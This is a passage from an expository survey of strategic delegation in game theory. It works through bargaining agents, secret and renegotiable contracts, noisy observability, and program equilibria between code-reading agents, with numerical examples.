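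The speed at which software learns can have a similar effect. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms that each choose how fast their algorithm moves towards the more profitable of two prices. The low price is better for each firm whatever the other does, so both algorithms eventually settle on it, but the firms can still profit from high prices before then.

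A faster algorithm undercuts the rival sooner, which is profitable in itself. If undercutting is more profitable against a high-priced rival, the firms' choices are substitutes. A faster algorithm then also slows the rival's price cuts, so each firm always wants to be faster. If undercutting is more profitable against a low-priced rival, the choices are complements, and a faster algorithm makes the rival cut prices sooner too.

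In one example from Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, each firm earns 8 if both prices are high and loses 1 if both are low. If only one firm undercuts, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. Undercutting gains 1 against a high price and 2 against a low one, so the firms' price choices are complements. If the rival's algorithm learns at a speed of 1 and both firms start with a 90% chance of charging the high price, a firm does best with a speed of about 0.91. They prove that, for some payoffs and starting points, both firms choose limited speeds in equilibrium and high prices last longer. Both algorithms are faithful, since each adjusts only towards its own firm's profit.

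## Bargaining through an agent tougher than oneself

The car owner in the first example got a better price by giving her salesman a price floor, but her buyer bargained for himself. If the buyer can also send an agent, both sides may choose agents that are tougher than they are. They may then end up with no deal, because either side can refuse, whereas two firms with aggressive managers still sell their goods.

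A principal can make an agent tougher by giving it a false walk-away price, as when a seller gives a salesman a price floor above the lowest price the seller would accept. The agent can also be more patient than the principal, so that it loses less by waiting, or it can dislike making concessions so much that it would rather lose the deal. Some people negotiate this way because of their temperament or their contracts, and the owner of a software negotiator can write this behavior into its instructions.

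### A false walk-away price

Suppose a buyer values a good at 100 and the seller's cost is 60, so a deal creates a gain of 40. Each principal gives an agent a limit, and the agents split the difference between the two limits. With honest limits the price is 80, and each principal gains 20. If the buyer's agent uses a limit of 80 instead of 100, the price falls to 70 and the buyer gains 30.

If the seller's agent also exaggerates by 20, both limits are 80 and the price is 80 again. If each side exaggerates by 21, the limits are 79 and 81, so the agents find no price that both accept, and the principals lose the whole 40 gain from trade. The table shows what each side gains, with the buyer first.

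| | Seller honest (60) | Seller exaggerates (81) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer honest (100) | 20, 20 | 9.5, 30.5 |
| Buyer exaggerates (79) | 30.5, 9.5 | 0, 0 |

In the quantity example, each owner did better by distorting, whatever the other did. Here, exaggerating by 21 is better only against an honest rival. Against a rival who also exaggerates by 21, an honest owner earns 9.5 and an exaggerating owner earns nothing. Economists call this kind of game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

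If principals can choose any limit, the buyer's best reply is to match the seller's limit, which brings the price down to the lowest the seller's agent will accept. Against an honest seller, the buyer would pay 60 and take the entire gain. Likewise, Cai and Cont note that a seller who knew the buyer's valuation could set a price target at that valuation and leave the buyer with nothing. Honest limits are therefore not an equilibrium, but any pair of equal limits from 60 to 100 is. Principals who aim for different equilibria may get no deal. They can also get stuck without one. For example, if the buyer's limit is 50 and the seller's is 110, neither can reach a profitable deal by changing only their own limit.

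*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) assumes that greater toughness always raises the risk of breakdown, which leads to a single prediction. Two bargainers in the same position split the gain equally, and a bargainer who is more risk-averse than the other gets less.

Two sides can split a gain equally and still lose much of it. Suppose each side chooses a toughness between 0 and 1/2. If they agree, each receives a fraction of the 40 equal to its own toughness divided by the total. The chance of breakdown equals that total. In equilibrium both choose 1/4, so half of all negotiations fail and each side expects 10, compared with 20 if an equal split were certain. If both chose 1/8, the split would still be equal, but each would expect 15.

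### More patience

The price formula in the car example comes from Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers, in which both sides value a gain less the longer they wait for it. A side's patience, d, is the fraction of a gain's value that remains for that side after one round of delay.

A proposer offers the other side just enough to make it accept now, which is what it could get by refusing and proposing in the next round. Let x be the share that side 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that side 2 keeps when it proposes. Then:

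1 − x = d₂y and 1 − y = d₁x

If side 1 proposes first, its share is therefore:

x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂)

| First proposer's patience | Share if the other side's patience is 0.9 | Share if the other side's patience is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% | 34% |
| 0.95 | 69% | 51% |

Suppose both principals have a patience of 0.9 and the buyer proposes first. If they bargain in person, the buyer gets 53% of the gain of 40 and pays about 79. If the buyer sends an agent with a patience of 0.95, the buyer's share rises to 69% and the price falls to about 72. The seller accepts the first offer, so the buyer never has to wait. If the seller also sends an agent with a patience of 0.95, the price goes back to about 79.

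A more patient agent gets a larger share whatever the other side does, so each principal always gains by making its agent more patient. An agent with a patience of 0.99 would get 84% against one with 0.95. But the principals together lose nothing, because the agents still agree at once.

The bargainers agree at once only because each knows how patient the other is and can work out the lowest offer the other will accept. Suppose an agent misjudges the other side's patience and holds out for ten rounds. If the agent's patience is 0.95 per round, the gain is still worth 60% of its original value to the agent, but only 35% to a principal whose patience is 0.9.

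### A dislike of conceding

Suppose the seller can make one final offer. A buyer who values the good at 100 would accept 99, so the seller has no reason to ask for much less. Now suppose the buyer's agent has announced that it will pay at most 70, and would lose 15 in pay or reputation by going back on this. The agent would still accept any price up to 85, so the seller asks for 85. To hold the price at 70, the agent's loss from backing down must be at least 30, its entire gain from buying at 70.

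*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose both a minimum acceptable offer and a cost of backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when the cost was high enough to make the minimum credible, but responders often chose a lower cost. Responders did not change their commitments when they learned that the proposer had also committed, so the risk of deadlock does not seem to have restrained them.

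### Limits the other side cannot see

In most negotiations, each side knows only its own value or cost. Suppose the value and the cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the agents again split the difference between their limits. If both principals set honest limits, the agents make every worthwhile deal and each side gains 8.3 on average. But either principal could then do better by exaggerating.

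In one equilibrium, a buyer with value v sets a limit of 2v/3 + 8⅓, and a seller with cost c sets a limit of 2c/3 + 25. With a value of 100 and a cost of 60, the limits are 75 and 65, and the price is 70. If the buyer's value were 80, the buyer's limit would be about 62, below the seller's 65, and the agents would miss a deal worth 20.

The agents reach a deal only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. They therefore miss about 44% of worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones, so only 16% of the possible gain is lost. Each side gains 7.0 on average.

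Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when both sides have private information, even the best bargaining procedure loses some of the gains from trade. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* compares this minimum loss with the loss in about 265,000 negotiations over used cars at wholesale auctions. The actual loss was larger, so private information was not its only cause.

An agent may also misunderstand its instructions. Burtraw (1993), in *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation*, studies principals who communicate their instructions imperfectly. If their agents fail to agree, the dispute goes to arbitration or some other procedure. As the errors shrink towards zero, the outcome approaches just one of the many equilibria that exist without errors.

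Private information can also cause delay. Kosterina (2021), in *Delegated Bargaining*, models a principal who can send an agent better informed about how costly an agreement would be. The opponent makes all the offers. In equilibria with delay, the agent accepts the first offer if the cost is low enough. Otherwise the offers rise gradually until the agent accepts one or the principal steps in and settles immediately.

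The agent in this model accepts lower offers than the principal would, but helps her avoid agreements that cost too much. Kosterina finds that the agent benefits the principal only at the start, so using one in long negotiations gains the principal nothing. The opponent does better when the agent's interests are closer to the principal's.

A tougher agent may not get better terms. In *Strategic union delegation and strike activity*, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch model a union that can send delegates who maximize the wage, such as senior members, or delegates who maximize the surplus. When there is private information, the wage-maximizing delegates do not always win a higher wage.

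### Misstating preferences

John Nash proposed a way to predict bargaining outcomes without modelling the offers. His bargaining solution, which is distinct from the Nash equilibrium, is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains in utility. These utilities also reflect each side's attitude to risk.

Suppose two people divide a sum of money. One is risk-neutral, so a share of 1 − x is worth 1 − x to him. The other is risk-averse, and a share of x is worth √x to her. The product (1 − x)√x is highest when x is 1/3, so she gets a third. If she sends a risk-neutral agent, the product becomes (1 − x)x, and she gets half.

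Crawford and Varian proved in 1979 that, in a game of this kind, each side does best to report that it is risk-neutral, whatever the other reports. Two bargainers dividing a single good therefore split it equally. The distortion wastes none of the good, and the more risk-averse side gains from it. Burtraw found in 1992 that there are many equilibria if the bargainers can choose from a wider range of utility functions.

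With several goods, distorted preferences can make agents divide them inefficiently. Suppose two heirs divide 100 bottles of red wine and 100 of white. The first heir's utility from r red and w white bottles is r^0.8 × w^0.2, and the second prefers white just as strongly. If they bargain in person, Nash's solution gives each heir 80 bottles of the wine they prefer and 20 of the other.

Now suppose only the first heir sends an agent, whose utility is r^0.6 × w^0.4. The agent puts more weight on white wine than the heir does, so Nash's solution gives it more white, for a total of 75 red and 33 white. To the first heir, this is as good as having 5% more of both wines than without the agent. The second heir is about 10% worse off.

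If both heirs can choose their agents' tastes in this way, the first chooses r^(2/3) × w^(1/3) and the second chooses r^(1/3) × w^(2/3). Each heir gets 67 bottles of their favourite and 33 of the other, and both are 4% worse off than if they had bargained in person.

Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, studies two principals who choose agents to bargain over two goods. In a leading case, both principals choose agents who differ from themselves, unless the two principals have identical tastes. One principal may gain at the other's expense, but often both lose.

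The loss depends on which preferences the principals can choose. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) lets each side report any utility function that is not risk-loving, along with a rule for breaking ties. He proves that one equilibrium outcome is what the two sides would get by spending equal budgets at market prices. In the wine example, this is again 80 bottles and 20.

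Each heir can get 80 bottles of their favourite wine and 20 of the other if both agents act as if they were risk-neutral and valued the two wines equally. Nash's solution then allows any division that gives each heir 100 bottles, and the tie-breaking rule can select this one. Neither heir gains by switching agents, because Nash's solution always gives each side at least half the most it could get. The other heir would therefore still get at least 100 bottles, and 80 and 20 is the best choice from the 100 that remain.

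### Agents who decide what happens if talks fail

In these examples, the principals get nothing if their agents fail to agree. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, considers two nations that can still act alone if talks fail. Each divides its resources between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both nations, such as cutting carbon emissions. The agents resemble elected politicians, with fixed pay and their own views on the two goods.

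Segendorff compares agents who only bargain with agents who also decide what their nation does if talks fail. In the second case, a nation whose agent cares little about the public good will contribute less if talks fail, so the other agent has more to lose from a breakdown and makes larger concessions. The table shows Segendorff's example of two identical principals.

| | Agents' taste for the private good | Resources spent on the public good | Each principal's payoff |
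|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | none sent | 80% | 1.278 |
| Principals bargain in person | none sent | 90% | 1.340 |
| Agents bargain, principals decide if talks fail | 0.28 | 86% | 1.327 |
| Agents bargain and decide if talks fail | 0.50 | 75% | 1.223 |

The principals' own taste for the private good is 0.20. When agents have full authority, each principal chooses an agent with a much stronger taste for it, and both principals do worse than if they had never negotiated. This cannot happen when the principals decide what to do after a breakdown, because a principal who bargains in person always gets at least the payoff from no agreement. Segendorff proves that even then, at least one principal does worse than if both had bargained in person.

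Labour negotiations can have the same problem. Chatterjee and Saha (2013), in *Bilateral delegation in wage and employment bargaining in monopoly*, find that when both sides delegate, the total gain shrinks so much that they cannot both benefit. A side's payoff can also fall as its bargaining power rises.

### Experiments with people

People who bargain face to face in a laboratory usually capture almost all the possible gain, but negotiations elsewhere often break down. *Bargaining through agents* (Schotter, Zheng and Snyder, 2000) attributes the difference to the use of agents outside the laboratory. In its experiment, inefficiency increased substantially when agents bargained instead of principals.

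Chlaß and Miettinen tested binding limits without using agents. A proposer offered a division of 12 euros. If the responder refused, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first announce a binding minimum. A purely selfish responder should demand 10 euros, but responders demanded only about half the total. When both players could commit at the same time, responders' demands were even closer to half, and proposers also committed to an equal split.

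With either kind of commitment, players in late rounds captured almost all of the possible gain, while without commitment refusals remained common. But the players knew exactly how much they were dividing, so half was an obvious limit, and principals with private values and costs have no such midpoint.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether agents get better terms. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) required some proposers to hire agents from a competitive market. These agents offered responders significantly more than principals did themselves. Choy and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the agents' contracts and on how much power responders have to reject offers.

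Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found in *Strategic Delegation* that proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, even though the delegate did not serve as a commitment. Responders also benefited from sending a delegate if the proposer could see the delegate's incentives. If the proposer could not observe the delegation, the responder got less, because proposers expected a delegate to accept tougher offers.

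## Secret instructions and instructions that can be changed

Most of the gains described so far require the other side to know the agent's objective and to expect it to last. Many real instructions meet neither condition. Firms often keep pay contracts private, and the parties can usually renegotiate them.

### Why a secret distortion unravels

In the quantity example, each of two owners had a manager act on a unit cost of 2/5 instead of the true 1/2. Each firm then made 1/5 and each owner earned 18, in units of 1/900. If the contracts are secret, the first owner expects the rival to make 1/5 whatever she writes in her own contract, because the rival will never see it. Her most profitable reply is to make 0.15, which is what an honest manager would choose. Switching to an honest contract therefore raises her profit from 18 to 20.25. The other owner has the same incentive. The only outcome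 in which neither owner gains from a secret change is the one where both managers are honest and each firm makes 1/6.

If the instructions are secret, the rival cannot respond to them, so making the agent depart from what is best for the principal only hurts the principal. The contract does not have to state the principal's true objective, since a manager whose bonus depends on producing exactly 1/6 would do just as well.

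Giving an agent a false limit in bargaining can benefit the principal even when the limit is secret, because the limit directly affects the price the agents agree on. But this is bluffing, and a faithful agent that could choose its own demand would bluff too.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, gave the general proof that secret contracts do not commit an agent. The proof applies when some contract can remove the ordinary agency problems, when the agent weighs money against effort just as the principal does, and when both facts are common knowledge. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they fail, a contract that a principal writes only to motivate or insure the agent may also commit the agent. For example, a client may pay a lawyer by the hour because the lawyer does not want to bear the risk of a long case. The other side can guess this without seeing the fee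 agreement, and will expect the lawyer to be in no hurry to settle.

Publishing managers' pay may not reveal their objectives. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos mention an argument that listed companies can commit to their managers' contracts because many countries require them to disclose managers' pay. But they add Katz's objection that these disclosures give the amounts paid, not the rules that produced them. The same salary could come from a reward for profit or for sales.

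### Threats that the agent never carries out

Koçkesen and Ok study a game in which secrecy does less damage. Player 1 makes player 2 either a low or a high offer. If player 2 accepts the low offer, player 1 gets $5 and player 2 gets $1. If she accepts the high offer, player 1 gets $1 and she gets $5. If she refuses, both get nothing. When player 2 plays in person, she accepts either offer, so player 1 makes the low one.

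Player 2 can instead hire an agent on one of two contracts. The tough contract pays the agent only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one, and the weak contract pays for accepting either. Player 1 can see that there is an agent but not which contract the agent has. A low offer earns player 1 $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, while a high offer always earns $1. So player 1 makes the high offer if the chance that the contract is tough is above 4/5.

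In one kind of equilibrium, player 2 hires a tough agent and player 1 makes the high offer. Player 2 has no reason to switch secretly to the weak contract, because an agent under either contract would accept the high offer. The tough agent's threat to refuse a low offer does not hurt player 2, since the agent never has to carry it out. The same is true of the stubborn agent in Schelling's game. A manager with a sales bonus, by contrast, produces more than the owner would like, so the owner gains from secretly removing the bonus.

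There is also an equilibrium in which player 2 hires nobody, because player 1 would make the low offer to an agent too. Koçkesen and Ok find this implausible. It requires player 1 to think that an agent's contract may well be weak. But an agent with a weak contract would get player 2 only the $1 she could get alone, and she would also have to pay the agent. So if player 2 hires an agent, player 1 should conclude that the contract is tough.

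Koçkesen and Ok extend the argument to games in which the players take turns and see each other's moves. If some Nash equilibrium gives the principal more than playing in person, and the other side never acts against its own interest in that equilibrium, the principal will hire an agent if the agent is cheap enough. This depends on the other side drawing the right conclusion from the hiring, and they note that an experiment on this kind of reasoning gave mixed results. The experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy does not test it, because its players could not choose to play for themselves, so the other side could learn nothing from meeting a delegate.

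The result does not cover the quantity and price examples, because the managers there choose at the same time and each game has a single equilibrium. Koçkesen and Ok say that this creates severe difficulties for the models of Vickers, Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas. If the firms choose in turn, the second firm can still gain from a secret contract, but not from a plain sales bonus. In the example where managers chose one after another, the second manager produced 1/4 when the owner's best reply was only 1/6, so the owner would secretly cancel the bonus. A contract that the owner would not secretly change must have the manager produce the owner's best reply if the first firm keeps its output low, and flood the market only if the first firm produces more.

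Koçkesen and Ok also assume that only one side can hire an agent. When both can, the results are weaker and many more outcomes are possible.

### Contracts that the rival may see

*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also describes situations where an unobserved agent helps the principal. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the agent incentives or direct instructions, whether the game repeats, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation.

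Suppose that in the two-offer game, player 1 learns the contract with probability p. Even if player 1 makes the low offer whenever the contract stays hidden, a tough agent brings player 2 $5 with probability p, while a weak agent always brings $1. The tough contract is therefore better if p is above 1/5.

In the quantity example, suppose that only the first owner can distort, that the rival sees the contract with probability p, and that nobody at the first firm knows whether the rival has seen it. The owner's best contract then leads the manager to produce 1/(6 − 2p), and the gain from distorting shrinks gradually as p falls. If the rival always sees the contract, the firm produces 1/4 and the owner earns 28.1, compared with 25 under an honest contract. If the rival has a 50% chance of seeing it, the firm produces 1/5 and the owner earns 27. With a 10% chance, the owner earns 25.4.

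### Signals that are slightly wrong

The result is very different if the rival always gets information about the contract but that information is sometimes wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise of this kind eliminates the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, used a game much like Bagwell's example. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

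| | Follower yields | Follower plays normally |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is aggressive | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays normally | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower can see the leader's move, she yields to an aggressive leader and plays normally against a normal one. The leader therefore chooses aggression and gets 4.80 instead of 3.20.

Now suppose the follower sees a signal that is wrong 1% of the time. If she is certain that the leader is aggressive, she will treat any other signal as an error and yield anyway. But then the leader can play normally and collect 6.40. So the leader cannot always choose aggression in equilibrium, and the only equilibrium without randomizing is the one where both play normally. An owner has the same problem when a rival gets slightly unreliable reports about the manager's contract. If the rival is sure that the owner wants an aggressive manager,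 it will ignore reports that the manager is honest.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players randomize. In one equilibrium of the game above, the leader is aggressive 99% of the time. The follower always yields after an aggressive signal and yields 49% of the time after a normal signal. A normal signal is equally likely to be true or an error. The leader earns 4.78 on average, almost as much as with perfect visibility. With 10% noise, the leader still earns 4.60. Van Damme and Hurkens argue that players should settle on this equilibrium, although another mixed equilibrium is close to normal play.

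Huck and Müller ran the game with 120 students in Berlin, who each played five rounds, with a new partner every time. There were 20 leaders for each level of noise. The table shows how many leaders chose aggression.

| Noise | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 18 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 14 |

Bagwell's prediction looks plausible for inexperienced players who face 10% noise, but leaders became more aggressive with practice. Huck and Müller attribute the drop in the game without noise to boredom. Followers in the noisy games learned the leader's true move after every round, so they could see how leaders usually behaved. Someone negotiating with an unfamiliar agent would not have that experience.

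Other theorists have found exceptions. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that in almost all games of this type, at least one of the outcomes possible under perfect observation remains possible when there is a little noise. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos mention a 1999 result by Maggi that commitment keeps some of its value if the leader has private information. The follower then does not know in advance what the leader will do, so even a noisy signal can tell her something.

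A small cost of observing the leader's action can undermine commitment as much as noisy observation does. A follower who is sure that the leader is aggressive has no reason to pay to check, so the leader can play normally. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games with such a cost are the same as if the follower could see nothing, but commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the follower choose how precise a signal to pay for, and finds a mixed equilibrium that keeps the full value of commitment.

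### Preferences that spread unseen

Whether others can see a player's preferences also affects which preferences spread through a population. In *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007), if nobody can see anyone else's preferences, a population stays at any strict Nash equilibrium, meaning one where a player who changes strategy alone does worse.

Suppose people meet in pairs and choose A or B. Two people who choose A get 2 each, two who choose B get 1 each, and two who choose differently get nothing. If everyone plays B, a newcomer who tries A gets nothing. But if newcomers sometimes recognize each other, and are never mistaken when they do, they can play A together in those meetings and B in all others. They never do worse than the others and sometimes do better, so they spread.

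As Pardo (2017) explains in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, Dekel and colleagues found that a strict Nash equilibrium can become unstable in this way even if such recognition is very rare. Pardo shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria remain stable however often it arrives, because acting on such a weak signal is not worth the risk of getting nothing. But a noisy signal does not always protect the existing behaviour, as with the optimistic players whom Heifetz and colleagues studied.

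### Rewriting the contract

Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, observe that courts do not typically interfere when both parties agree to replace a contract. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* contrasts contracts with capital investment. A firm cannot easily reverse its decision to build a factory, but it and its manager can drop a pay contract as soon as both would gain.

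Whether the principal and agent would both gain from a change of instructions depends on who provides the agent's reward. In Schelling's game, once the rival has gone Right, switching from Up to Down would raise the principal's payoff by 1 and lower the agent's by 1. If the principal is the one paying the agent 1 for Up, she can offer the same payment for Down and keep the gain. If the agent's reward comes from elsewhere, she must pay it 1 to make up for the loss, which cancels her gain. An insurance company that sues to protect its own reputation is therefore harder for the principal to persuade to change course than a salesman whose commission she pays.

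Koçkesen and Ok conclude that if the principal and agent know the same things and can change the contract at any time for free, delegation has no commitment power, even if the contract is public. Some commitment power can return if changing the contract costs money. In the game with the two offers, getting a tough agent to accept a low offer is worth only $1 to player 2, so she will not pay $1 or more to rewrite the contract. Someone who can edit a software agent's instructions for free does not have this source of commitment.

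Commitment can also survive if the agent knows something the principal does not. Suppose the car owner cannot tell whether her salesman is facing a buyer with $10,000 or one with $5,500, and her only choice is whether to waive the $6,000 floor when he asks. With the richer buyer, he earns commission on $2,000 with the floor and on $5,000 without it, so he would always claim that the buyer was poor. Waiving the floor gains the owner $2,750 from a poor buyer but loses her $3,000 from a rich one (ignoring commissions), so she should refuse unless more than about 52% of buyers are poor.

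Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. If the firm and its workers have the same information, the contract cannot deter entry, because they would rewrite it once the competitor had arrived. But if either has private information, output can stay higher than would otherwise be profitable, because the informed party may not have an incentive to be honest when they negotiate a cut. Private information usually makes a contract worse for its signers, but here it can help them keep the competitor out.

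*Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) models two principals who announce their contracts publicly but can always replace them in secret, and whose agents have private information about themselves. Koçkesen and Ok report that the public contracts may still have commitment value if the principals and agents have different information when they sign. An agent can refuse a secret offer and keep the public contract, so any later deal must be at least as good for the agent. This result covers changes the parties make before play starts. *Commitment without reputation* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2015) considers games in which one side moves after the other. If contracts are public, the second mover gets the best payoff she can reach with a strategy that she and her agent would not later agree to change.

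### What repeated play reveals

A rival can learn how an agent behaves without seeing its contract. Suppose that, in the quantity example, the first owner secretly has the firm produce 1/4 every month instead of 1/6. In the first month the rival still produces 1/6, and the owner earns 18.75 instead of 25. Once the rival realizes that the higher output will continue, it cuts its own output to 1/8, and the owner earns 28.1 a month. Two months at 28.1 make up for the first month's loss.

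The owner could then earn 31.6 for one month by cutting output to 3/16. If the rival responds by returning to 1/6 permanently, the owner earns only 25 a month afterwards. She therefore keeps output at 1/4 if she values next month's profit at about 53% or more of the same profit today. An owner who ran the firm herself could build the same reputation, so a manager helps only if the rival finds the manager's behaviour easier to predict.

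If both firms know when the market will end, the owner has no reputation to protect in the last month. The rival expects her to cut output then, so she has nothing to protect in the month before either, and the same reasoning works back to the start. Her reputation can survive if the rival thinks her firm might be a commitment type, one that is unable or unwilling to change its output. *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games* (2016) shows that a model need not assume such types separately, because they can emerge from players' uncertainty about the payoffs.

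Repeated play reveals only what an agent does in situations that arise. If the rival in Schelling's game always goes Left, it sees the agent play Up every time and doesn't learn how the agent would respond to Right. To find out, the rival would have to try Right, and it would get 2 instead of 3 if the agent was stubborn.

The table shows how much of the gain from a distorted objective remains under different conditions. Each figure is the first owner's profit in the quantity example when only that owner distorts its agent's objective. With an honest contract, that profit is 25.

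| What the rival sees | Can the contract change? | What remains of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| The contract | No | All of it (28.1) |
| The contract, half the time | No | About two thirds (27) |
| The contract, with small errors | No | None without randomizing, but nearly all in one mixed equilibrium |
| Only that there is an agent | No | None if both sides choose at once and there is one equilibrium; possibly all if the agent only has to threaten |
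| The contract | Yes, for free | None if principal and agent know the same things; possibly some if they do not |
| Only past behaviour | Yes | Most of it after an initial loss, if the principal cares enough about the future |

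## Distorted objectives that leave both sides better off

When two owners got their managers to price less aggressively, both earned more, but at their customers' expense. Distorted objectives can also help both principals in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. A faithful agent defects whatever the other does, so two faithful agents leave each principal with 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

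*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a divorcing couple in this position. Each spouse can appear in person or hire a tough or flexible lawyer. A tough lawyer always fights. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and fights everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types. The table shows what the first spouse gets.

| First spouse's choice | Second has a flexible lawyer | Second has a tough lawyer | Second cooperates in person | Second fights in person |
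|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Tough lawyer | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Cooperate in person | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Fight in person | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is always at least as good as any other choice, and better if the other spouse hires one too. If both do, each spouse gets 3. Each lawyer then passes up the 4 that the client could get by fighting a cooperative opponent. But a client who hired a lawyer willing to take that 4 would face a fight and get only 2.

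A principal can get a similar result by changing an agent's payoffs, an idea from Amartya Sen and Werner Raub that Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) discuss in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. The agent values mutual cooperation at 4 and defecting against a cooperator at 3, so it wants to do whatever the other agent does. If both agents have these payoffs, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and each principal gets 3. If the other side sends a faithful agent, both agents defect and each principal gets 2, as they would have anyway. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium between two agents with the altered payoffs, so the principals must trust them to settle on cooperation.

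### Contracts that everyone can see

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, proved a more general result for agents whose contracts are common knowledge. Suppose an outcome is Pareto-optimal, meaning neither principal can gain without the other losing, and both principals do better in it than in some pure-strategy Nash equilibrium (one where nobody randomizes) of the original game. That outcome can then become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with delegation, meaning the only equilibrium where nobody relies on threats they would not carry out. The theorem does not apply to games without a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

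In the quantity example, the owners earn the most together if each firm makes 1/8. Each then earns 28.1, compared with 25 if both managers are honest and 18 if both owners reward sales. Suppose each owner publishes a contract that has the manager make 1/8 if the rival's contract contains the same clause, and 1/6 otherwise. If one owner drops the clause, her rival makes 1/6 and she can earn at most 25, so both keep it. The outcome is Pareto-optimal only for the two owners, since buyers pay 3/4 instead of the 2/3 they would pay if both managers were honest.

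*Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* considers owners who can renegotiate their managers' contracts before the contracts become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value because rivals see the final version before the managers choose. Renegotiation also allows many more outcomes, with profits ranging from the usual delegation level up to the cartel's. In the example, two owners who split the profit equally could each earn anything from 18 to 28.1.

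### Agents that read each other's code

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing what to do. This relies on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

A program can cooperate if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If only one does, the other faces defection and gets at most 2. Tennenholtz calls a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

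Comparing program texts is fragile, because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one has an extra space. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". They instead study programs that run each other, and so respond identically to any two opponents that behave identically.

Two programs that each run the other before choosing could run forever. One solution is for each to cooperate 5% of the time without running the other, and otherwise to run the other and copy its choice. Eventually one of the nested runs cooperates without starting another, and all the runs above copy it, so the two programs always cooperate. A program that always defects against one of them gets 4 in 5% of cases and 2 in the rest, for an average of 2.1, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

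Conditional promises by people can be circular too. Kalai and colleagues describe two retailers who each promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices could satisfy both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of the action that results from it. For instance, a retailer could promise to charge $50 less than the price printed in the competitor's advertisement.

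### Many possible agreements

Tennenholtz proved that programs like these can support more than cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. They can support any outcome that players can reach by randomizing independently, as long as each player gets at least its threat point, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. Each program plays its part if all the texts match, and punishes any player whose program differs. Economists call such results folk theorems, after similar results for repeated games.

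Kalai and colleagues extended this to outcomes that require the players to randomize together. Suppose two people can each fight for a prize or give way. If only one fights, that person gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, neither gets anything. Tossing a coin to decide who fights gives each person 5 on average. If they randomize separately, each with the same chance of fighting as the other, they get at most 3⅛ each on average, because sometimes both fight or both give way.

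They also don't need a trusted person to toss the coin. They agree in advance that the first player wins the prize if their numbers match and the second wins if they differ, and each then puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. A player who picks at random has an even chance whatever the other picks. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in any two-player game with a finite number of options, a single set of commitments can support every outcome that gives both players at least their threat points. The players can also decline to commit and play the original game.

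These theorems do not determine which outcome the players will reach, and some possible outcomes are bad. In the prisoner's dilemma above, there is a program equilibrium where the second player always cooperates and the first cooperates only half the time. The first player gets 3.5, and the second gets 2, which is what it would get from mutual defection. The second player cannot gain by submitting another program, because the first player's program would then always defect. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

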